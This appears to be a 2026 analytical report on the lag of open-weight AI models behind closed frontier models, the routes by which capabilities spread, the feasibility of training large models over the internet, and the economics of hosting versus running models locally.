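*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index to when its weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model on December 3, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears, it is always shortest on release day. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights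 came out on December 1.

Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap on its capabilities index over several months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, and simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, against American models.

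| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, at release and on December 3, 2026 | 64 and 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
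| CAISI | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Small models take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched it within a year.

### Why the measurements differ

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) drew a line through the lags on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026, the date of Raschka's 93-day measurement. Dborin didn't believe the forecast. Across 18 benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. Open models had gone from 15 months behind on coding to one or two, but had fallen further behind on most other tests, so an index that weights coding heavily will show them catching up.

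The gap also tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did as well on short tasks as a closed model released five months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when new. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning.

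The date of a comparison can also affect the measured lag. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two new closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its GLM-5.2 result didn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps. Epoch AI measured a longer lag in October, which may mean that open models hadn't yet done so, though Epoch AI used different tests.

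Even within a single index, scores are quite uncertain. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, at 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. That range is wider than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Averaging over several models helps, but a difference of one month is still too small to mean much.

All of these lags start when a closed model becomes available to outsiders. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer has a model for three months before releasing it and the measured lag is four months, the full lag is seven. The extra months give the developer time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but they don't help anyone who hasn't heard about the capability.

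It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's general average rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that the gap moves in cycles. A frontier developer jumps ahead with a breakthrough, such as training models to reason at length, until others work out how it was done. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the catch-up time halved with each one. However, three eras give only two halvings, and the paper measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. By then, closed developers may have released several better ones.

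### What four months is worth

A lag of a few months sounds short, but models improve quickly. The evaluation group METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A model four months behind can therefore handle tasks shorter by a factor of

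2^(4 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.2.

The best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so a model four months behind would manage tasks of about 12 hours. A user would hardly notice the difference on five-hour tasks but would notice it on a 20-hour task.

Mozilla's own figure is 1.74, because it assumes that closed models double their task length only every 5.5 months. It also estimates that open models double theirs every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would catch up completely in about 11 months. But the growth rate of closed models is uncertain, and a small change in it would reverse the conclusion. If closed models double every 3.6 months, open models are slowly falling further behind.

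The factor of 2.2 is more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, which would put the factor between 2.0 and 2.4. If METR misjudged how long people take to do the tasks, the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such a mistake would affect the leader and the follower alike.

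### How capabilities get out

AI capabilities used to spread mainly through publication. In 2019 OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of its model GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Anthropic followed the same policy of withholding details when it redacted parts of METR's recent assessment. Companies that release model weights often keep part of the method secret too. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found none that included the full recipe for the training data, so people who download these models can use them but couldn't recreate them.

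Employees still take secrets with them when they change companies, and Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly this way.

Developers can also learn from a competitor's model without knowing how it works. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, keeps the answers that pass some check, such as whether computer code runs correctly, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the weaker model worked examples of good reasoning that it might otherwise have needed a lot of trial and error to find. Distillation can be cheap. At $25 per million tokens (fragments of words), a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models in this way.

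Epoch AI's estimates suggest that followers have some such shortcut. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and scored slightly lower. GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations in training, a figure Epoch AI calls speculative, which is 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.3 over that period. They left distilled models out of their calculation because the compute for the final training run doesn't include what went into the teacher model. Distillation could explain part of the remaining difference, but so could Moonshot's own ideas.

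Developers of closed models can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning. To prevent it entirely, they would have to keep all outsiders from using the model and give up the revenue from selling access. Capabilities in an unreleased model are therefore much harder to imitate than those in a model on sale.

Theft would bypass this process and give the thief the capability on the same day as its developer. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

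Deliberate release is the only route that openly gives everyone a finished model. AISI stresses that release is also permanent, because the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often train away its refusals. Recipients can also improve the model. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, said that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stages of training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). Because the weights of GLM-5.2 were public, other developers could have tried to make the same improvements without paying for a new base model.

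### A few suppliers

Few companies make open-weight models worth copying, though anyone can hold a copy. In Epoch AI's data, the highest-scoring open-weight models of the year to April 2026 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, all Chinese companies. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, were open-weight. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

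The price of the final training run is too low to explain this. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3's took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The staff and experiments needed to find out what to train probably cost more, as they do at the frontier. A company that gives its model away also has trouble earning the money back. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for paying customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Other hosts can do the same, and the developer of an open model may receive nothing.

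Some developers of open-weight models have already begun to withhold weights or charge more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released its weights in 2024, but in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Alibaba publishes the weights of many models but withheld those of Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first price rise by an open-weight developer that Mozilla had recorded. Governments could also ban open weights, and Mozilla reports that the US government considered doing so during the summer but decided against it.

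So far, though, other developers have replaced those that stopped releasing their models' weights. Chinese developers took over the lead from Meta, and American companies have started to return. OpenAI released the weights of a smaller model in August 2025, and Amazon released those of Ergo in December 2026. Amazon has a business reason to release weights even if it doesn't sell the model, because it rents out the computers that people use to run it.

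Companies that are behind have another reason to publish their models' weights. Few customers will pay a high price for a closed model that is six months out of date, but many will try a free one, which gains its developer users and a reputation. This incentive weakens as a company catches up. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If Moonshot or DeepSeek took the lead, it would have much more to lose by giving its best model away. Open-weight models may therefore stay a few months behind even if their developers become as capable as the leaders.

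If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, people would keep improving the ones already in circulation, but new capabilities would spread more slowly. If the cost of training a model to a given capability fell sixfold each year, a group with $10 million would have to wait more than a year to train what first cost $100 million, instead of downloading something similar after about four months. The group would wait less if it started from the last good open-weight model or could distill a closed one.

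## Training large models across the internet

Several companies expect people who can't afford a frontier training run on their own to pool their ordinary computers over the internet and train models that rival those of the largest developers. Of all the forecasts about AI, this one most resembles the forecasts of home power and desktop manufacturing, because users would own the equipment. Gensyn's *Why the future of training is decentralized* cites as precedents SETI@home and Folding@home, projects in which volunteers lent their computers to science. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that people who see only a contest between the United States and China are missing a third competitor.

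Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that people often confuse training across the internet with one company linking its own distant data centers. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. The chips in such a run are spread out, but one company still controls all of them.

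### Why home connections are too slow

During training, chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change each weight to predict that text better, and update the weights. When many chips share the work, each processes part of the batch, and they average their proposed changes so that all copies of the model stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that chips in a data center do this several times a second. Internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet.

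Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out the consequence for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second. If each machine sends a 32-bit number for every weight and receives the average back, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

The run used 14.8 trillion tokens of training data in batches of 63 million, so it would need about 235,000 exchanges. These exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

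### Ways to send less

The simplest remedy is to exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, and then the groups average their total changes. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the 5,000 years to 10. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which makes training less effective as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of a centralized one.

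Machines can also compress what they send. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 32 would bring the 10 years down to about 15 months. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, went much further. They divided most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 to give its position, so the saving was

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times.

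Each machine saved most of what it had left out and added it to its next set of changes. The machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were training 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that compressed less, spent 82.1 percent of its time training. These percentages don't account for any loss of quality. Epoch AI thinks that loss is modest, because INTELLECT-1 scored about as well as a centrally trained model that had used a similar amount of compute.

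Both methods require each participant to hold the whole model, and 671 billion weights take up more than a terabyte even at 2 bytes each. Pluralis therefore splits the model into stages and gives each machine one stage, and each machine passes its results to a machine at the next stage. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's run of May and June 2026, which trained Pluralis-8B in seven stages. Uncompressed, one handover would be 671 megabits and take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be compressed to a hundredth of their size. Splitting also suits large models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data in each handover but quadruples the computation between handovers.

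The Pluralis run processed 63 percent as much text per unit of chip capacity as a central cluster, so it needed about 1.6 times the capacity. Its error was slightly higher than that of a central run that used the same compression, so the difference reflects only the effect of unreliable machines and connections, not the effect of compression.

In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) remove the handovers by giving each part of the model its own training goal. In a small test, this method reached a loss of 1.359, close to the roughly 1.32 of ordinary training. In a simulated network, though, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of the updates arrived on time. Avraham and colleagues found a stricter limit of about 85 percent for their own method.

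Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute. Much of the work is generating attempts at a task, and a machine that has downloaded the model can do this alone and send back only text. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. They generated these attempts with a slightly outdated version of the model, and it is unclear how this affects quality. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, but other flaws in the training could explain that. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

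*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on small devices, finds that most systems address only one of these problems. But Epoch AI concludes that some combination of the methods would probably make a frontier-scale run technically feasible.

### The runs so far

Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, which gives these estimates for the first three runs. Pluralis measured its own total.

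| Run | Developer | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |

Consilience scored 24.2 percent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing would score 25. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presented the run as proof that the method worked, and the company moved on to training several new models. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on the same test, slightly better than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens. This is an achievement for machines connected by ordinary internet links,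 but LLaMA-2-70B was almost three years old by then.

Covenant AI also had trouble finding enough participants. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* gives a start date of September 12, 2025 and a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Fewer machines took part than planned, so the developers had to extend the training schedule.

Pluralis had more would-be participants than places. People tried to join its run from 612 internet addresses, but the company admitted machines from only 208 because it allowed no more than 60 outside machines at once. Adding machines doesn't always help. The last stage was the slowest, but Pluralis didn't add machines to it because extra copies of that stage would have drifted further apart. At this run's pace, 10²⁶ operations would take more than 350 years.

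A donor can provide far more compute than these networks have gathered. In September 2026 a nonprofit project called Marin began training a model with 535 billion weights on compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens. That would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B took.

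### When internet runs might catch up

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest internet runs about 1,000 times below the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about 5-fold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5).

For a gap of 1,000 this gives five years. Epoch AI says five and a half, which would fit a gap of about 2,000.

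The gap may be smaller, since Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. Kaplan's statement also casts doubt on the fivefold growth rate, which rests on the kind of outside estimates he says were typically too high.

The growth rate for internet runs is doubtful too, because much of the growth since 2020 was from a base of tiny experiments. The largest run grew eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and the Covenant-72B report in March 2026, or about 4.7-fold a year.

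| Yearly growth of internet runs | Frontier run in 2026 | Yearly growth of frontier runs | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 1,000 times larger | 5 times | 5.0 |
| 20 times | 10²⁶ operations | 5 times | 3.9 |
| 20 times | 10²⁶ operations | none | 1.8 |
| 4.7 times | 10²⁶ operations | none | 3.4 |
| 4.7 times | 10²⁶ operations | 5 times | never |

The smaller frontier run helps the forecast, but the growth rates matter more. The efficiency penalty also matters, because the 3.9 years in the second row become 5.2 if an internet run needs six times the compute for the same result.

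A network that completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations still might not have a frontier model, because it would lack the leading developers' unpublished research.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin as yardsticks

Growth also depends on how much hardware people will contribute. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak in 2020, when many people joined to help with Covid-19 research, it had about 280,000 graphics chips and performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a fifth of those in a 10²⁶-operation training run.

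Graphics chips have become much faster since then. About 100 machines were working on Pluralis-8B at any one time, so 280,000 machines as productive as those could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. But this estimate assumes that a method tested on 100 machines works equally well on 2,800 times as many. Folding@home could grow so large because each volunteer's computer ran its own piece of a simulation without waiting for the others.

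Bitcoin shows how much equipment a network can attract by paying for it. Epoch AI values miners' hardware and sites at about $30 billion. Mining chips can't train models, but the same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

If training runs over the internet grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach the size set by Folding@home in 1.3 years and the size set by Bitcoin in 2.9 years. Epoch AI thinks growth could continue for 3 to 6 years, which implies a slower rate. It concludes that internet runs won't match the frontier this decade, though they may not trail far behind.

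That conclusion seems right, partly because better methods also help large companies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at Google, which can use the technique across its own data centers. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt anything useful that the internet projects invent.

### Would a paid network stay decentralized?

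People who already own a suitable computer don't need to buy chips, which is one advantage they have over a data center. At the speeds Pluralis achieved, 10²⁶ operations would take about 310 million machine-hours. If each machine drew 600 watts and power cost 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $32 million, compared with roughly $210 million to rent data-center chips for the same run.

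The advantage disappears once a network pays well enough for people to buy machines just to join it. Large operators would then have the same advantages as in bitcoin mining. A data center could do the run in about 70 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the run would cost about $5 million.

Training also benefits from fast connections, which mining hardly needs. Pluralis admitted only machines with download speeds of at least 200 megabits a second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer, so many were probably servers. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. But a training network can pay participants for steady work, so they wouldn't need to join pools to even out their income.

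Control is harder to spread out, because somebody has to check the work. A bad update to a model may look much like a good one, whereas Bitcoin blocks are easy to verify. In the Covenant-72B run, a validator program tested whether updates reduced the model's error and chose at most 20 participants per round. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and 16.9 had theirs accepted. Pluralis admitted machines through a single service and could expel a machine by not renewing its credentials, so the Nakamoto coefficient for admission was 1. The company's own machines also ran all of the first and last stages, which had 30 percent of the pooled computing capacity.

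Covenant AI paid participants through Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency. It left in April 2026, calling Bittensor "decentralization theatre" and alleging that co-founder Jacob Steeves kept control of the network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Covenant AI accused Steeves of cutting off its payments, among other things. He denied having the power to do that (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*).

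A contest called Teutonic replaced Covenant AI's project on Bittensor. Competitors submit whole models, and the owner of the best one receives all the rewards until somebody submits a better one, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. The organizer predicted a model with 1 trillion weights, while dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* presents a model from the contest with 10 billion. Winner-take-all rewards favor size even more than bitcoin's do, because a competitor with slightly less compute than the leader may earn nothing.

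## Where copied models are run

Others can download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but few people could run it at home. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the size of the weights at 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Even the smaller figure is more than 40 times the memory of the best gaming chip.

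Most people who want to use such a model therefore have to pay a hosting company, which runs the same weights for many customers. Memory is one reason, and cost is another. Even when a model fits on one chip, each answer costs far more if only one person uses it.

### Why shared chips are cheaper

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to move the weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits, which spend nearly all their time waiting when there is only one user. Hosts avoid this by handling requests in batches. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token of every answer in the batch.

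Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short conversations. The time per token is the longer of

size of the weights ÷ memory speed

and

2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ operations per second.

Reading the weights takes the same time whatever the batch size, while the arithmetic takes longer as the batch grows. The chip does both at once, so the total time is set by whichever is slower.

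Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of half a byte each, or 50 gigabytes. According to AMD, its MI355X chip reads 8 terabytes a second and performs up to 10.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300, a comparable chip, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the MI355X costs the same and stays busy, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes this much time and money:

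| Users at once | Time per answer | Chip cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 seconds | 1.9 cents |
| 10 | 6.3 seconds | 0.19 cents |
| 100 | 6.3 seconds | 0.019 cents |
| 316 | 6.3 seconds | 0.006 cents |
| 1,000 | 19.8 seconds | 0.006 cents |

With 316 users, each gets an answer as fast as a single user would, at 1/316 of the cost. Beyond 316, arithmetic becomes the limit, so adding users slows everyone down without making answers cheaper.

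Real chips don't quite reach these savings. Mishra reports that an Nvidia H100 running a model with 7 billion weights produces about 90 tokens a second for one user and 4,800 for a batch of 64, a gain of 53 times instead of 64. Long conversations reduce the gain further, because the chip also has to read a separate stored record of each one. But Solmaz (2026) estimates in *Entries for July 14, 2026* that serving one user at a time can still cost up to a thousand times as much per token as serving many together.

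Sharing a chip saves money by pooling demand, as sharing generators did for Insull's customers. Someone who rents the chip for an hour and asks for ten answers uses it for about a minute, so each answer costs $1.09 instead of the 1.9 cents it would cost if the chip were kept busy. Batching saves more, because the arithmetic circuits are over 99 percent idle even during that minute, and people who question a model at the same moment can share one reading of the weights. Simultaneous use brings no such saving with generators, since two households that cook dinner at the same time need twice as much capacity as one.

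The savings favor companies over households, but they don't require one giant company. In the example, the savings stop growing at 316 simultaneous users per chip. The number is much higher for Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro. Most of K3's weights are in 896 blocks called experts, and each token uses only 16 of them, so the average expert handles one token in 56. To keep the experts as busy as the chip in the example, a host would need a batch of about 17,700 tokens. This helps explain why Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. No household could fill such a batch, but many companies probably could.

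Customers who want faster answers pay more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a version of the model that runs two to three times as fast. It costs $20 per million tokens written instead of $10, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum. Part of the higher price may come from running smaller batches, which is one way to get that speed.

### What the largest open models need

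K3's weights, as Moonshot released them, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Eight B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory and are roughly the smallest Nvidia data-center system that can run the model. Dell's copy of the model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists a B300 server as compatible, so a business can buy one from an ordinary supplier.

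| Way to run K3 or K3.1 Pro | Cost |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's service (K3.1 Pro) | $10 per million tokens written |
| 8 rented B300 chips | $87 an hour, or $760,000 a year |
| 64 rented B300 chips | $694 an hour, or $6.1 million a year |
| 16 linked DGX Sparks, small Nvidia desktop computers | about $100,000 to buy |

A hobbyist could buy the desktops, but they would be a poor investment. If they wrote 20 tokens a second, day and night for five years, they would produce 3.2 billion tokens, which Moonshot would sell for about $32,000. Moonshot also charges for the tokens a model reads, which narrows the gap with the price of the desktops, but the hobbyist would have to pay for electricity.

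Ordinary server memory costs less than the memory on AI chips but is much slower. Featherless, a hosting company, calculates that using ordinary memory would limit K3 to about 11 tokens a second at best. Featherless has an interest in discouraging people from running their own models, but the calculation is simple. Each token requires reading about 52 gigabytes of weights, and the memory delivers 576 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a model that writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would take about 45 minutes to begin its answer. Ordinary memory also became much more expensive in late 2025 and early 2026, as AI data centers bought up the supply.

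Compression reduces the memory a model needs, with some loss of quality. Unsloth publishes versions of K3 that store many of the weights in as little as about one bit each. But 2.8 trillion weights at one bit each would still take up 350 gigabytes, and a top gaming chip has 32 gigabytes of memory.

### How much use goes through hosts

Nobody has a reliable figure for how use divides between hosts and people's own machines, because hosts report their traffic but people who run models themselves usually don't. The hosts' traffic is very large. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter in August 2026, the first time an open-weight model had led. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, another host, handled 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Matching Fireworks would take 40 million home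 machines, each handling a million tokens a day.

Surveys of developers show how popular open models are, but not where they run. In Mozilla's survey, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Of the 1,411 developers asked about the challenges of open models, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure and 23 percent the difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

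Many businesses fall between the two groups because they run their own copy of a model on rented chips. They control the model and can keep their data away from other AI companies, but a cloud company owns the equipment.

Competition seems to make hosts pass much of the saving from batching on to customers. Erdil estimated that hosts of two LLaMA models in 2024 charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. mlechner argues in *The Economics of LLM Inference* that companies that develop models have a structural cost advantage over companies that only host them. If so, hosting could become more concentrated than batching alone would make it. But several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one host can switch without changing models.

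### When a smaller model is enough

Pooled demand matters much less when a model fits on a machine its user already owns. Mozilla describes East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose problems with their cassava plants. The model is small enough to run on the phone itself, so farmers can use it where there is no signal and where they couldn't reach a remote model, however cheap.

Other users run models locally for different reasons. A doctor or lawyer may not be allowed to send clients' files to an outside company. A local model keeps working when the internet or a hosting service fails, and its supplier can't withdraw it or change its behavior. It also has no usage limits, so its owner can leave it working all night.

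Saving money is usually a weaker reason to run a model on one's own hardware. A gaming chip that draws 600 watts and writes 100 tokens a second uses about 28 cents of electricity per million tokens, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. In 2024, hosts already charged as little as 20 cents per million tokens for a small LLaMA model. Someone who already owns the chip may not mind paying slightly more for electricity than a host would charge.

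The most recent estimate, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, is that frontier performance takes 6 to 12 months to reach a home computer with a single top gaming chip, which then cost less than $2,500. For example, a model with 32 billion weights from the South Korean company LG scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests.

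Mozilla's more recent figures suggest the lag may be considerable. In September 2026, the best open model was 3 points behind the best closed one on a general index. The best model that could run on one server was 10 points behind the top score, and the best that could run on one graphics chip was 23 points behind.

Models take even longer to reach phones. The investor Tunguz calculates that a model matching GPT-4o could run on a phone 23 months after GPT-4o appeared. He bases this on a test of short programming problems, which is weak evidence that the phone's model could handle long tasks.

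Progress also makes hosted models cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. By the time a local model is good enough for a user's task, a hosted model may therefore do it almost for free. Meanwhile, the largest open models have become even harder to run on home computers. K3 has about four times as many weights as DeepSeek-V3 had in December 2024.

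A hosting company may run the model even when a modest one is enough for the task. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that open models will take over more repetitive work, such as routine business processes, but it measures this by their share of the market for hosted models.

### Personal agents

A personal agent is a program that acts for its user, for instance by answering mail or editing files. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's computer and can call either a company's model or a local one. If millions of people ran agents like this at home, AI might look decentralized even if most of the computation still happened in a few companies' data centers.

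Moonshot's programming agent, Kimi Code, runs on the user's computer and normally sends its requests to Moonshot's servers. The user's computer holds the record of the work, but the K3 model keeps no memory between requests, so the program has to send much of that record to the host again at each step, including the model's earlier messages and reasoning.

Users may not notice where the model runs. Ollama is best known for running models on one's own computer, but iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that Ollama offered K3 through the cloud.

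A host's control over an agent depends on what happens after the host refuses to serve it. Moonshot's service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so switching suppliers may take only a few changes in the agent's settings. If the agent uses an open-weight model, another host can supply the same one. If it uses a closed model, the developer can cut it off and force its user to find a substitute. In both cases, the agent's files and passwords stay on the user's machine, and cutting off the model doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

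Agents could also make local use more practical. A person asking one question at a time can't fill a batch, but someone with 20 agents can batch their requests on one machine. Slow answers also matter less when the agents work overnight.

### Groups that run their own copies

A group that wants to avoid hosts doesn't need to run a model as cheaply as they do. Eight B300 chips rent for about $62,500 a month. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises chips up to the B300 by the hour, with no contract and about 90 seconds of setup, though a customer who needs eight linked chips might have to wait. The rental company could see who was paying, but it wouldn't necessarily know which model the customer was running or why.

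If the group uses the chips for a single agent that writes 100 tokens a second, each million tokens costs $241, or 24 times Moonshot's price for K3.1 Pro. A business would not pay that to sort invoices, but a criminal group might pay it to keep a host from seeing its requests.

A group with more work can pay much less per token by filling its own batches. If it ran 250 agents at 20 tokens a second each, the chips would generate 13 billion tokens a month. Moonshot would charge $130,000 for the same output, about twice the rent on the chips. The group would gain little from sharing chips because it has enough steady demand of its own, like a data center that runs its own gas turbines.

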